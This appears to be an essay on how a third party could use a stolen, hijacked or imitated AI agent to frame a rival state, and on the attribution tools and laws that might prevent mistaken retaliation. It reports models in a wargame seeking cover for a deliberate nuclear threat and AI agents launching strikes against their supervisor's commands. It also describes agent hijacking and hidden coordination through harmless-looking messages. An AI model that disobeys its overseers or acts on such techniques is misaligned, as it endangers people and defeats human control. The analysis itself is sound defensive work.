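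These accidents resemble an attack by a hijacked agent because the owner's forces take an action their leader didn't choose. They show how the models handled doubt about a rival's intentions, but not doubt about who had acted. Some models tried to benefit from the confusion. One reasoned that its rival might mistake its accident for a calculated move, which would provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. An owner that thought this way about a hijacking might not report it.

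*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to questions about nuclear policy. In crises, the models recommended nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. The combined rate for nuclear use and nuclear threats ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. It averaged 31 per cent when the models advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States.

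The same model often gave different answers when asked the same question again. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and on 24 per cent some runs recommended a nuclear option while others recommended a non-nuclear one. A victim that consulted its AI adviser only once could get a warlike answer by chance.

Jensen and colleagues didn't give the models the option of asking for more information, which is what a victim of a catalytic attack most needs to do, so the percentages are a poor guide to whether the models would wait. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of crisis questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers.

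None of these studies appears to have tested how uncertainty about the attacker's identity affects the response. Payne's models always had one known rival. Rivera's cyberattack scenario comes closer, but comparing it with an invasion doesn't isolate the effect of that uncertainty. Jensen and colleagues didn't compare known attackers with unknown ones, though some of their 76 crisis scenarios may leave the attacker unnamed. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) measured legal and moral risks.

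Two other studies also left out retaliation. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which compared answers in different languages, only the model's side had nuclear weapons. *Age of LLM* (2026) describes a two-player strategy game in which 46 matches ended with a nuclear launch. The loser had no warning in any of them, so the study did not test whether a model would fire back before the bomb landed.

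A fairly simple experiment could fill this gap. Researchers could give a model the evidence from Norland's blackout, vary how strongly it pointed to Sudland, and let the model investigate, call Sudland or strike. Repeating the test with a deadline would show whether the model strikes on weaker evidence when waiting could mean losing its forces.

### Automatic retaliation as a trigger

A government can make its threats more believable by giving up some control over them. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) asked British MPs and members of the public to imagine Russia invading Estonia and threatening NATO with nuclear weapons. They found some evidence that people took the threat more seriously if a machine would carry it out, although the results weren't consistent across the samples. Schwartz and Horowitz think governments may be tempted to build such systems, though they don't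 recommend it.

Automatic retaliation deters an owner because it can't hope that the victim will lose its nerve. It also gives a catalyst a known trigger. In the opening illustration, the plan had about one chance in 170 of success, mostly because the victim was unlikely to blame the owner and then retaliate in time. Suppose that Norland instead announces that its systems will strike Sudland whenever Sudland's agent attacks its power grid, and that Westmark can produce the evidence those systems look for. The last two probabilities rise from 0.5 and 0.1 to almost 1. The chance of success becomes

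0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12

or about one in eight, which is twenty times as high. A lower bar for what counts as an attack would raise it further, because Westmark would no longer need to cause serious harm.

The best argument for such a rule is that it would make Sudland guard its agents more carefully, since Sudland would suffer for any attack made with them. But guarding them can't stop Westmark from using a copy it stole years ago or imitating an agent from outside. Keeping the trigger secret would make it harder to forge, but then the rule wouldn't deter anyone.

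The Soviet Union's Dead Hand system, also called Perimeter, left the final decision to launch to a person, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, and checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it detected an explosion and couldn't reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker.

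Those checks reduced the risk of launching after an earthquake or a faulty sensor, but none of them identified the attacker. A third country could have met every condition by destroying the Soviet leadership with a smuggled bomb, and the officer would probably have blamed the Americans.

Some teams in the wargame reinvented this arrangement by handing authority to lower-ranking commanders or to machines, to protect themselves against the weakness in their command networks. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network, and planned to tell the enemy about this order. A catalyst could have started a nuclear war with a cyberattack on that team's command network. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear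 weapons. But a human commander following an order like that team's would be nearly as predictable as a machine.

### Confirmation and gradual responses

Norland could make its trigger harder to forge by requiring several signs of Sudland's guilt. Suppose a real attack by Sudland would leave each sign 80 per cent of the time, and Westmark could forge each one 50 per cent of the time. If the signs are independent and Norland requires two, a real attack would meet the condition 64 per cent of the time and a forgery 25 per cent. With three, the figures are 51 and 12.5 per cent. Each extra sign Norland requires makes it less likely to be deceived, but also less likely to respond when Sudland is guilty.

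The benefit disappears if one seized copy of Sudland's agent supplies all the signs at once. Useful confirmation would come from something Westmark doesn't control, such as an informant in Sudland's command or troop movements that only a government planning a war would order.

Norland could also scale its response to its confidence that Sudland was responsible. It might first disconnect the affected networks, close the border and demand an explanation, then strike back only if the evidence against Sudland became strong. Azerbaijan did something similar after the drone strike in Nakhchivan, taking measures that, unlike an air strike, it could reverse once tensions eased.

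A gradual response can still set off the cycle of alarms that Kahn described. In the wargame's second scenario, 81 per cent of teams put their nuclear forces on alert. Steps that limit further damage inside Norland are safer than steps that threaten Sudland, but they do less to deter Sudland if it is guilty. Norland might therefore add a public promise to punish whoever turns out to be responsible.

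### Forces that survive and time to investigate

A country with secure forces can afford to wait, as Schelling argued, and a simple rule shows when waiting is worthwhile. Let q be the chance that another day of investigation will clear Sudland, and C the cost of attacking an innocent Sudland. Let ℓ be the chance that Norland loses its ability to retaliate during that day, and V the value of that ability. Ignoring other costs, Norland should wait if

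q × C > ℓ × V

Suppose that Norland is 80 per cent sure Sudland is guilty and that, if Sudland is innocent, Norland's investigators have a 25 per cent chance of clearing it on any given day. Then q is 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.05. If C and V are equal, Norland should wait as long as its risk of losing its forces that day is below 5 per cent. If Norland keeps its missiles on submarines that no enemy can find, that risk is close to zero, so even a small chance of new evidence justifies waiting.

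Waiting also makes retaliation more likely to hit a guilty owner. If a week of such investigation fails to clear Sudland, Norland's confidence rises from 80 to 97 per cent. But the past cases suggest that investigators work more slowly. If they had only a 5 per cent chance each day of clearing an innocent Sudland, a week without clearing it would raise Norland's confidence to only 85 per cent. Survivable forces let a government wait, but waiting helps much more if its investigators are quick.

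A catalyst therefore has a reason to make the victim fear for its forces. After finding Sudland's apparent agent in its power grid, Norland may wonder whether the same intruder is waiting in its missile command. Checking could take weeks, and finding nothing wouldn't prove the system was clean. Westmark could add to this fear by leaving traces of an intrusion in the command network, even if it couldn't disable anything there.

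Ashton Carter, who later became US defence secretary, warned that the superpowers could come to fear so much for their command systems that they would seriously consider striking first. The wargame by Schneider and colleagues is the best evidence against his warning. But some teams in the wargame automated retaliation or delegated it before any attack, which gave up the time they would have had to investigate one.

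Ordinary military improvements can preserve that time. Schneider and colleagues recommend command networks with fewer central hubs and more alternative connections, so that no single intrusion can cut off communications across the whole force. Johnson thinks AI could also help, for example through long-endurance drones and weapons that resist jamming, which would make leaders less afraid of losing everything in a first strike. Norland could also keep a small part of its force on separate equipment that shares no software with the rest. Its leaders would then know they could retaliate later even if the intruder had reached everything else.

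### If AI systems held their own forces

No AI system is known to control retaliatory forces of its own, so what follows is inferred from these cases. An AI power might be able to wait much more easily than a human government, because it could keep copies of itself in many data centres, some disconnected from any network. Losing one site would do it little harm, and the surviving copies could still retaliate later, as missile submarines at sea can after an attack on their country.

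But identical copies share the same weaknesses. A rival that had seized one could search in private for an input that disabled or hijacked them all. An AI victim that suspected this might go from feeling safe to believing it could lose its entire force within seconds. It would have reason to keep some reserves running on different software, which couldn't fail in the same way.

Giving every copy the authority to retaliate would be dangerous. Suppose that each of 100 copies would wrongly strike after a particular forged attack 2 per cent of the time, and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of them strikes is

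1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

A catalyst would need to fool only one copy. The inconsistent answers that Jensen and colleagues found make this a realistic worry. Requiring most of the copies to agree would prevent stray launches, but it wouldn't help against a forgery that fooled them all for the same reason.

Central orders to hold fire might not be enough either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a simulation in which AI agents launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. An AI power that wanted time to investigate would need to keep the weapons out of each copy's reach, so that a disobedient copy couldn't fire.

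AI systems might also be able to show one another the code that governs their retaliation. An owner that read this code would find the threat very believable, but a catalyst that read it would learn exactly what to forge. The code could instead commit the victim to wait for a set period and investigate before any strike. That would deter a guilty owner almost as well if the victim's forces were sure to survive, and it would give an innocent owner a known amount of time to respond.

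An inquiry is harder if the victim suspects that the intruder has altered the victim's own copies, because those copies would examine the logs, judge the owner's explanation and advise on whether to wait. The victim would need investigators that the intruder couldn't have reached, such as a copy that had been offline since before the attack. It would then have to update that copy without presenting the forged evidence as fact.

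## How an owner could show that its agent was stolen or imitated

If Norland holds its fire after the blackout, Sudland gets a chance to persuade a suspicious rival that it never gave the order. How much a piece of evidence helps depends on how much less likely a guilty Sudland would have been to produce it. In terms of odds,

odds of guilt after = odds before × P(evidence | guilty) / P(evidence | innocent)

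An owner would deny the attack whether or not it was responsible, so a plain denial tells Norland almost nothing. Engineers are building many tools that show who an AI agent works for, but mostly so that honest agents can identify themselves to a shop or an employer. Sudland has the harder job of showing that an agent was not working for it.

### Signed commands and agent identifiers

A digital signature needs a pair of keys. A commander in Sudland keeps a private key secret, and the agent holds the matching public key. The commander's software computes a signature from the private key and the text of an order. The agent uses the public key to check that the signature fits that exact text, and refuses any order that fails the check.

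Companies already do something similar for shopping. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes how Google's Agent Payments Protocol ties a customer's signed permission to a hash of the purchase. A hash is a short code computed from data, and any change to the data changes the code, so an agent with permission to buy shoes can't use it to buy a television. The paper's own protocol also makes each permission valid only once. A military version could stop an intruder from passing off Sudland's order to map Norland's power grid as an order to shut the grid down.

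Signed commands mainly help the owner of a hijacked agent. Suppose Sudland's records contain signed orders to map the grid but none to attack it, along with an email from a stranger telling the agent to cut the power. Those records would make a hijacking believable, although a guilty Sudland could have written the email itself.

Signatures reveal less about the attack itself, since a guilty owner can leave its signature off and a thief can use a stolen key. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that people often leave agents' fixed keys and tokens in unprotected files and logs. It recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires the agent to also prove that it holds a private key, so a stolen token is useless on its own. If a chip holds the private key and never releases it, Westmark can't copy the key and would have to break into one of Sudland's machines to use it. Sudland would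 then at least have a particular machine to examine.

Agent identifiers are names or numbers that let others recognise an agent. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, points out that engineers haven't always distinguished the identity of a piece of software from that of one running instance of it. The distinction is crucial for a seized copy, which is Sudland's software but not one of the instances Sudland started. If Sudland gave every instance its own number and key, and lodged the list with a neutral country, it could show that the attacking agent wasn't on it.

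But a guilty Sudland could have kept an instance off the list. The list would also have to cover any helper agents that an agent creates for part of a task. And whoever keeps the list would learn how many agents Sudland has, which few armed forces would want to reveal. Flanagan has a similar worry that identifiers could let different services piece together what a private user is doing.

### Authenticated delegation

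Authenticated delegation is a verifiable record of who authorised an agent and what it may do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes building it from the systems that already let people log in to one website with an account from another. The person proves their identity to a provider, which issues a token, a small signed file. A second token describes the agent. The person signs a third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and limits what the agent may do. It should also include an expiry date or an address where others can check whether the person has withdrawn it. A service that trusts the provider can verify all three tokens before it lets the agent in.

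Many agents use a person's login. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains one of the main login standards, warns that nobody can then tell from the logs whether the person or the agent acted, even after an attacker has manipulated the agent. Its members have seen private equity firms give AI assistants this kind of access to email and documents. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends a token that names both the person and the agent, so that the record distinguishes them. A defence ministry that lets agents use officers' logins loses evidence that it might need later.

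Neither an impostor without stolen keys nor a copy seized without tokens could produce a valid delegation token, but a hijacked agent could, because its token is real. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) argues that knowing an agent's identity and that someone delegated power to it doesn't establish that a particular request was approved. It proposes a proof that covers the agent, the request, the circumstances and the rule that allows the request, while keeping private details hidden. Sudland might use a proof like this to show, without revealing its agent's orders, that they complied with a ban on attacking power stations, but Norland would still have to trust that there were no other orders.

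That problem is much worse between rival states than between companies. A shop can trust the provider that vouches for a customer, but Sudland's provider would probably be a Sudland ministry, which a rival would have little reason to trust.

### Attestation

Attestation is cryptographic evidence of which software is running on which machine. A security chip computes a hash of the software as it loads. An inspector sends the machine a random number, and the chip signs the number and the hash with a key that can be traced to its manufacturer. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hash with the approved software's hash. The random number prevents the machine from reusing an old answer.

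Attestation would expose an imitation that claimed to be one of Sudland's approved agents, because its software has a different hash. It would also expose a seized copy, which has the right hash but runs on the wrong machine. But neither has to undergo a check before breaking into a power grid, so attestation protects conversations between agents better than it protects targets. A hijacked agent might pass the check, because a planted email changes what the agent reads but not its software.

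Attestation also can't rule out an attack from secret machines. To rule that out, Norland's inspectors would need a reliable count of Sudland's AI chips and some idea of where each one was.

Another weakness is that the suspect owns the hardware. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company published an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access and equipment costing less than $1,000, they extracted secret keys, including some attestation keys, from up-to-date servers with Intel and AMD processors. A cloud customer can hope that the cloud company won't take its own servers apart, but Norland can't assume that about Sudland, so it would also want inspectors or tamper-proof seals on the machines.

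### Tamper-evident logs

A log is tamper-evident if anyone who changes it leaves a detectable mismatch. The usual method is to chain the entries together. If eₙ is the latest entry and H is the hash function, each new code is

hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Changing Monday's entry changes Monday's code and every code after it. Sudland could send the latest code to a neutral country every midnight without revealing anything useful about the log. If Norland accused Sudland on Thursday, Sudland could open the log and show that it still produced the codes deposited on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. The deposits couldn't show whether Sudland had altered entries made since the last one, so frequent deposits are better.

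*Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, combines such records with attestation and receipts. The aim is to let an auditor reconstruct everything from what a person wanted to what the agent did. But the draft also raises the question of whether an agent's records faithfully represent its actions. A chain of hashes shows that nobody rewrote the log afterwards, but not that the entries were true to begin with.

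Even a complete log might not show whether Sudland gave an order. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that agents can coordinate through messages that look harmless even to someone who can read every word. If Sudland did give an order, it could have hidden it in a routine weather report.

Logs are still the best evidence an owner has of a hijacking, because they may contain the instructions the attacker planted. They can also support a claim that somebody stole a copy of the agent, if they recorded the transfer of its files out of the owner's systems. If the attacker impersonated an agent, logs can show only that Sudland's declared agents were doing something else, which doesn't rule out that Sudland used an undeclared one.

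These measures are much more persuasive together. If Sudland signs its orders, attests its machines, registers its instances and deposits its log codes every hour, it would need a separate force with its own machines, staff and chain of command to attack secretly. Sudland could build one, but it would be expensive and give Norland's spies more to find. The evidence therefore makes the guilty explanation more complicated, but it can't prove innocence. Sudland would need all this in place well before the blackout, because records started afterward are worth very little.

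### A warning one hour before the attack

An owner can cancel keys in a moment, but not every system stops accepting them at once. Some check a list of cancelled keys each time, while others accept a token until it expires. Permissions can also overlap. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme, VERA, in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent line of authorisation remains valid. This makes sense in an office, where one manager withdrawing permission shouldn't stop another's work, but after a theft Sudland would have to find and cancel every line.

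Suppose Sudland discovers at 14:00 that somebody copied its agent's files three weeks earlier. It cancels the agent's keys, calls Norland, and describes the stolen copy. At 15:00 the stolen copy, which Westmark controls, blacks out a city in Norland.

Cancelling the keys didn't stop the attack, because the copy runs on Westmark's machines and got into the grid through a software flaw. If it had also tried one of the old keys, up-to-date systems would have rejected the key and recorded the attempt. That record would suggest the attacker didn't have Sudland's new keys, though Sudland could have used an old key on purpose.

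The call is better evidence than the keys. Norland recorded the time of the call on its own clock, so Sudland can't have invented the warning afterwards. The call also gave Norland an hour to switch parts of the grid to manual control, which may be why the copy blacked out one city instead of four. If Sudland had wanted the attack to succeed, it would have had good reason not to call.

It still looks suspicious that Sudland would discover a three-week-old theft one hour before the attack. One innocent explanation is that Westmark noticed the keys had stopped working, realised that Sudland knew about the theft, and attacked before Norland could prepare. A warning three weeks earlier would have avoided the coincidence and given Norland time to check it.

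In the earlier crisis, the marks of Sudland's agent made Norland 94 per cent sure (odds of 16 to 1) that Sudland was guilty. Norland retaliates when it is more than 80 per cent sure. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| What Sudland does | Chance if innocent | Chance if guilty | Norland's confidence in Sudland's guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns before the attack, and a false warning is costly | 10% | 0.5% | 44% |
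| Warns before the attack, and a false warning is cheap | 10% | 5% | 89% |
| Claims theft only after the attack | 80% | 60% | 92% |

An early warning protects Sudland in the first row but helps it little in the second. With these numbers, Norland holds back only if a guilty Sudland would have sent such a warning no more than 2.5 per cent of the time.

A claim made after the attack has little effect, even when it is true. If an owner didn't learn of the theft in time to give a warning, its best hope is evidence it recorded before the attack, such as the deposited log codes or documents from an earlier investigation into a missing disk.

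### Whether to admit a theft

An owner that finds a theft therefore has a strong reason to report it, but also several reasons to keep quiet. If Sudland reports a theft, Norland learns that Sudland's defences failed and may learn what the agent could do. Sudland may also have to switch the agent off just when it needs it most. If Norland is planning an attack, it learns of a good time to strike.

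Let t be the chance that the thief uses the copy to frame Sudland, r the amount by which an early report lowers the chance of mistaken retaliation, D the damage from that retaliation, and W the cost of revealing the weakness. Sudland gains by reporting if

t × r × D > W

If t is 0.02 and r is 0.5, reporting a theft is worthwhile only if the retaliation would be more than 100 times as bad as the embarrassment. It probably would be for a government that fears a missile strike. It may not be for a company, because the company would lose customers and contracts by admitting the theft, while the whole country would suffer the strike. A government that relies on a private company's agents would need to require the company to report thefts.

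Norland, however, has to consider that Sudland might falsely report a theft to prepare an excuse. Sudland could announce in March that somebody stole its agent and then attack with that agent in April.

A report is convincing if a guilty owner would lose more by making it than it would gain from the excuse, but an innocent owner would lose less than it would gain from the protection. Sudland can probably best achieve this by giving Norland the means to detect and block the agent. A guilty Sudland would then lose the weapon it was about to use, whereas an innocent one would lose a tool that a thief already has. A guilty Sudland could still attack with a different agent, but the earlier report wouldn't cover that one.

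Sudland could also take the agent out of service for several months and let outsiders confirm that it had. Or it could promise to compensate anyone harmed by the stolen version, whoever was running it. A government that planned to use the agent would find that promise expensive, since it would be paying for its own attack. But an honest owner would also have to pay if the thief is active, so Sudland might want to limit the amount.

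A more discreet option is a sealed report. Sudland writes down what it knows about the theft, computes a hash of the document and gives only the hash to a neutral country, so nobody learns of the weakness. If Norland later accuses Sudland, Sudland can open the document, and the hash shows that it was written before the attack. But Sudland could deposit a false report every month and open only a convenient one. To prevent this, the neutral country would have to count the deposits and insist that Sudland eventually open them all. A sealed report also doesn't help Norland protect itself, so it is weaker evidence of good intentions than a phone call.

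### Outside investigators

Norland might believe an outside inspection of Sudland's records more readily than Sudland's own account. The investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face is a partial precedent, because outsiders examined the company's files, but OpenAI limited what they covered. A military owner would want much tighter limits. Inspectors could reasonably see the orders, network records and key lists for the week of the attack without seeing the agent's weights or its other targets. But the more Sudland withholds, the less reason Norland has to believe that Sudland is innocent.

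In March 2010 an explosion sank a South Korean warship, the *Cheonan*, killing 46 sailors. South Korea brought in experts from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden, and after about eight weeks the investigators concluded that a North Korean torpedo was responsible. North Korea denied it and asked to send its own inspectors, but South Korea refused. South Korea didn't launch a military strike, which shows that a government with good reason to suspect its enemy can wait for outside investigators, even after dozens of deaths. However, these investigators had torpedo parts from the seabed to examine, and North Korea never opened its records to them.

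*Stateless Attribution* (2017), a report from the research organisation RAND, proposed a permanent body of independent experts to investigate major cyber attacks, with no governments as members. Excluding governments would make its findings harder to dismiss as propaganda, but would also cut the investigators off from secret intelligence. Such a body would be more useful in a suspected catalytic attack if it had agreed its procedures with both rivals beforehand. Otherwise, negotiating who may enter a data centre could take longer than the victim is willing to wait.

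### Who is responsible in law

The usual starting point is the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. They aren't a treaty, but courts and governments rely on them heavily. Under them, a state is responsible for the acts of its officials and of people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Building a weapon that somebody else steals doesn't by itself make a state responsible for the thief's attack. If Westmark runs a seized copy, the attack is Westmark's act, and the same reasoning probably applies to an agent that Westmark hijacks.

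A malfunction is a weaker defence than theft. A state is responsible for its officials' actions even when they exceed their orders. No court has decided whether an AI agent counts as an official or as something officials use, but a government that deploys an agent against a foreign network would have trouble disowning what the agent did there. If Sudland mistook a hijacking for a malfunction and apologised, it could be accepting responsibility for an attack it didn't carry out. It should also avoid celebrating the attack, because endorsing an act can make a state responsible for it. In 1980 the International Court of Justice held Iran responsible for the continued occupation of the American embassy in Tehran, partly because its leaders had endorsed what the militants did.

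Sudland could still be at fault if it was careless or stayed silent. States have a duty of due diligence, which roughly means taking reasonable steps to stop others from using their territory to harm another state. The leading case began in October 1946, when two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it concluded that Albania must have known about them and held it responsible for not warning the ships.

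By analogy, if Sudland knows that an intruder controls an agent in one of its data centres and says nothing, it may owe Norland compensation for the blackout even though Westmark caused it. The analogy is weaker for a seized copy, which runs on machines outside Sudland's territory. Governments also disagree about whether due diligence is a binding rule for cyber operations. UN experts adopted a version of it in 2015, but only as a voluntary norm. A clear duty to report stolen military agents would help, partly by making silence look guiltier and a report less like an excuse.

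Norland also faces legal risks if it takes countermeasures. A countermeasure is an act that would normally be illegal but that a state may take, without using force, to make another state stop breaking the law. Norland would normally have to ask Sudland to stop and offer to negotiate first, though it can take urgent steps to protect its rights. It should also prefer reversible measures. If Sudland turns out to be innocent, Norland's good faith doesn't excuse it, because the commission says that a state relying on its own assessment acts "at its own risk".

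A missile strike can't be a countermeasure, so Norland would have to call it self-defence against an armed attack by Sudland. The United States made a similar argument in April 1988, when it destroyed Iranian oil platforms four days after an American frigate, the *Samuel B. Roberts*, hit a mine in the Persian Gulf. Its evidence included other mines found nearby, with serial numbers that matched an Iranian series. In 2003 the International Court of Justice called the evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Both Iran and Iraq had been laying mines during their war, so signs of Iranian minelaying elsewhere didn't prove who had laid the mine that the frigate hit.

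A match between the intruder and Sudland's agent would probably meet the same objection, because it would identify the weapon but not who used it. But the ruling came 15 years after the strikes, and international law can more easily decide who pays compensation after a mistaken war than prevent one. If Norland hit an innocent Sudland, its strike would look like an unlawful use of force, and Sudland could claim self-defence. Some lawyers would excuse an honest and reasonable mistake, but there is no settled rule.

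Norland has one legal option that doesn't require it to blame anyone. Under the plea of necessity, a state facing a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest may break an obligation to another state if it has no other way to protect that interest and doesn't seriously damage the other state's essential interests. Norland might use the plea to justify shutting down a hacked server in Sudland while the server was still attacking hospitals, but it wouldn't cover destroying a data centre the next day.

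### What exists in 2026

Most technical work on agent identity is at an early stage and concerns business. Companies have begun to offer products, such as the platform Jadhav (2026) describes in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*, which controls agents as they run and has optional hardware monitoring. In one American government effort, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how organisations should cancel agents' keys and make agents' logs tamper-proof. Their planned NIST project covers agents inside organisations and initially excludes external agents from untrusted sources. That makes sense for a first project, but it leaves out attacking agents.

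Even a single government has difficulty identifying its own AI agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, chief information officer of America's intelligence community, said in August that the government had no single identity system for agents across its agencies. His office planned to begin testing tools in the autumn. If two American agencies can't yet reliably recognise each other's agents, the United States might need time to establish that none of its agents had carried out an attack for which it was falsely blamed.

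Work on international standards is also slow. Forkast reports that participants at the IETF's 126th meeting voted 154 to 51 to set up a group on communication between agents, then rejected its proposed scope by 124 to 38. A request for a session on tracing agents' actions (Kühlewind, 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*) also failed in July. The following meeting, in San Francisco, did include a session on the topic, which Flanagan attended. An agreed standard would let Norland's experts read Sudland's records without first learning a private format, but neither government would have to use it.

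The most prominent new arrangement for sharing news of incidents is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. In the full text, reproduced in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), governments and companies commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning. They recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and AI control incidents, and the theft of a military agent could count as such an incident.

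The wording is weak, however. The signatories didn't set a deadline for an alert or say what it should contain. They promised to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", so there is no common alert system yet. Developers also agreed to have ways to shut down models they control. This would help with a hijacked agent but not with a seized copy.

The list of signatories is a bigger problem. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and the statement remains open to others. The Dutch government's list, published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, making nine governments, but has only nine companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are on both. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign,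 although the American treasury secretary took part in the discussions. Russia isn't on either list.

The governments that signed the Paris Call are mostly on good terms and would probably call one another anyway. A third party trying to start a war would be more interested in a pair such as the United States and China, and the Paris Call gives neither a duty to warn the other. A few other channels do connect rivals. In 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to use their Cold War risk reduction centres for messages about cyber incidents and to open a direct phone line between senior officials. Since 2024 the UN has also kept a directory of officials whom governments can contact about a serious cyber incident. A government could use any of these to warn that its agent had been stolen, but the government receiving the warning would still have to decide whether to believe it.
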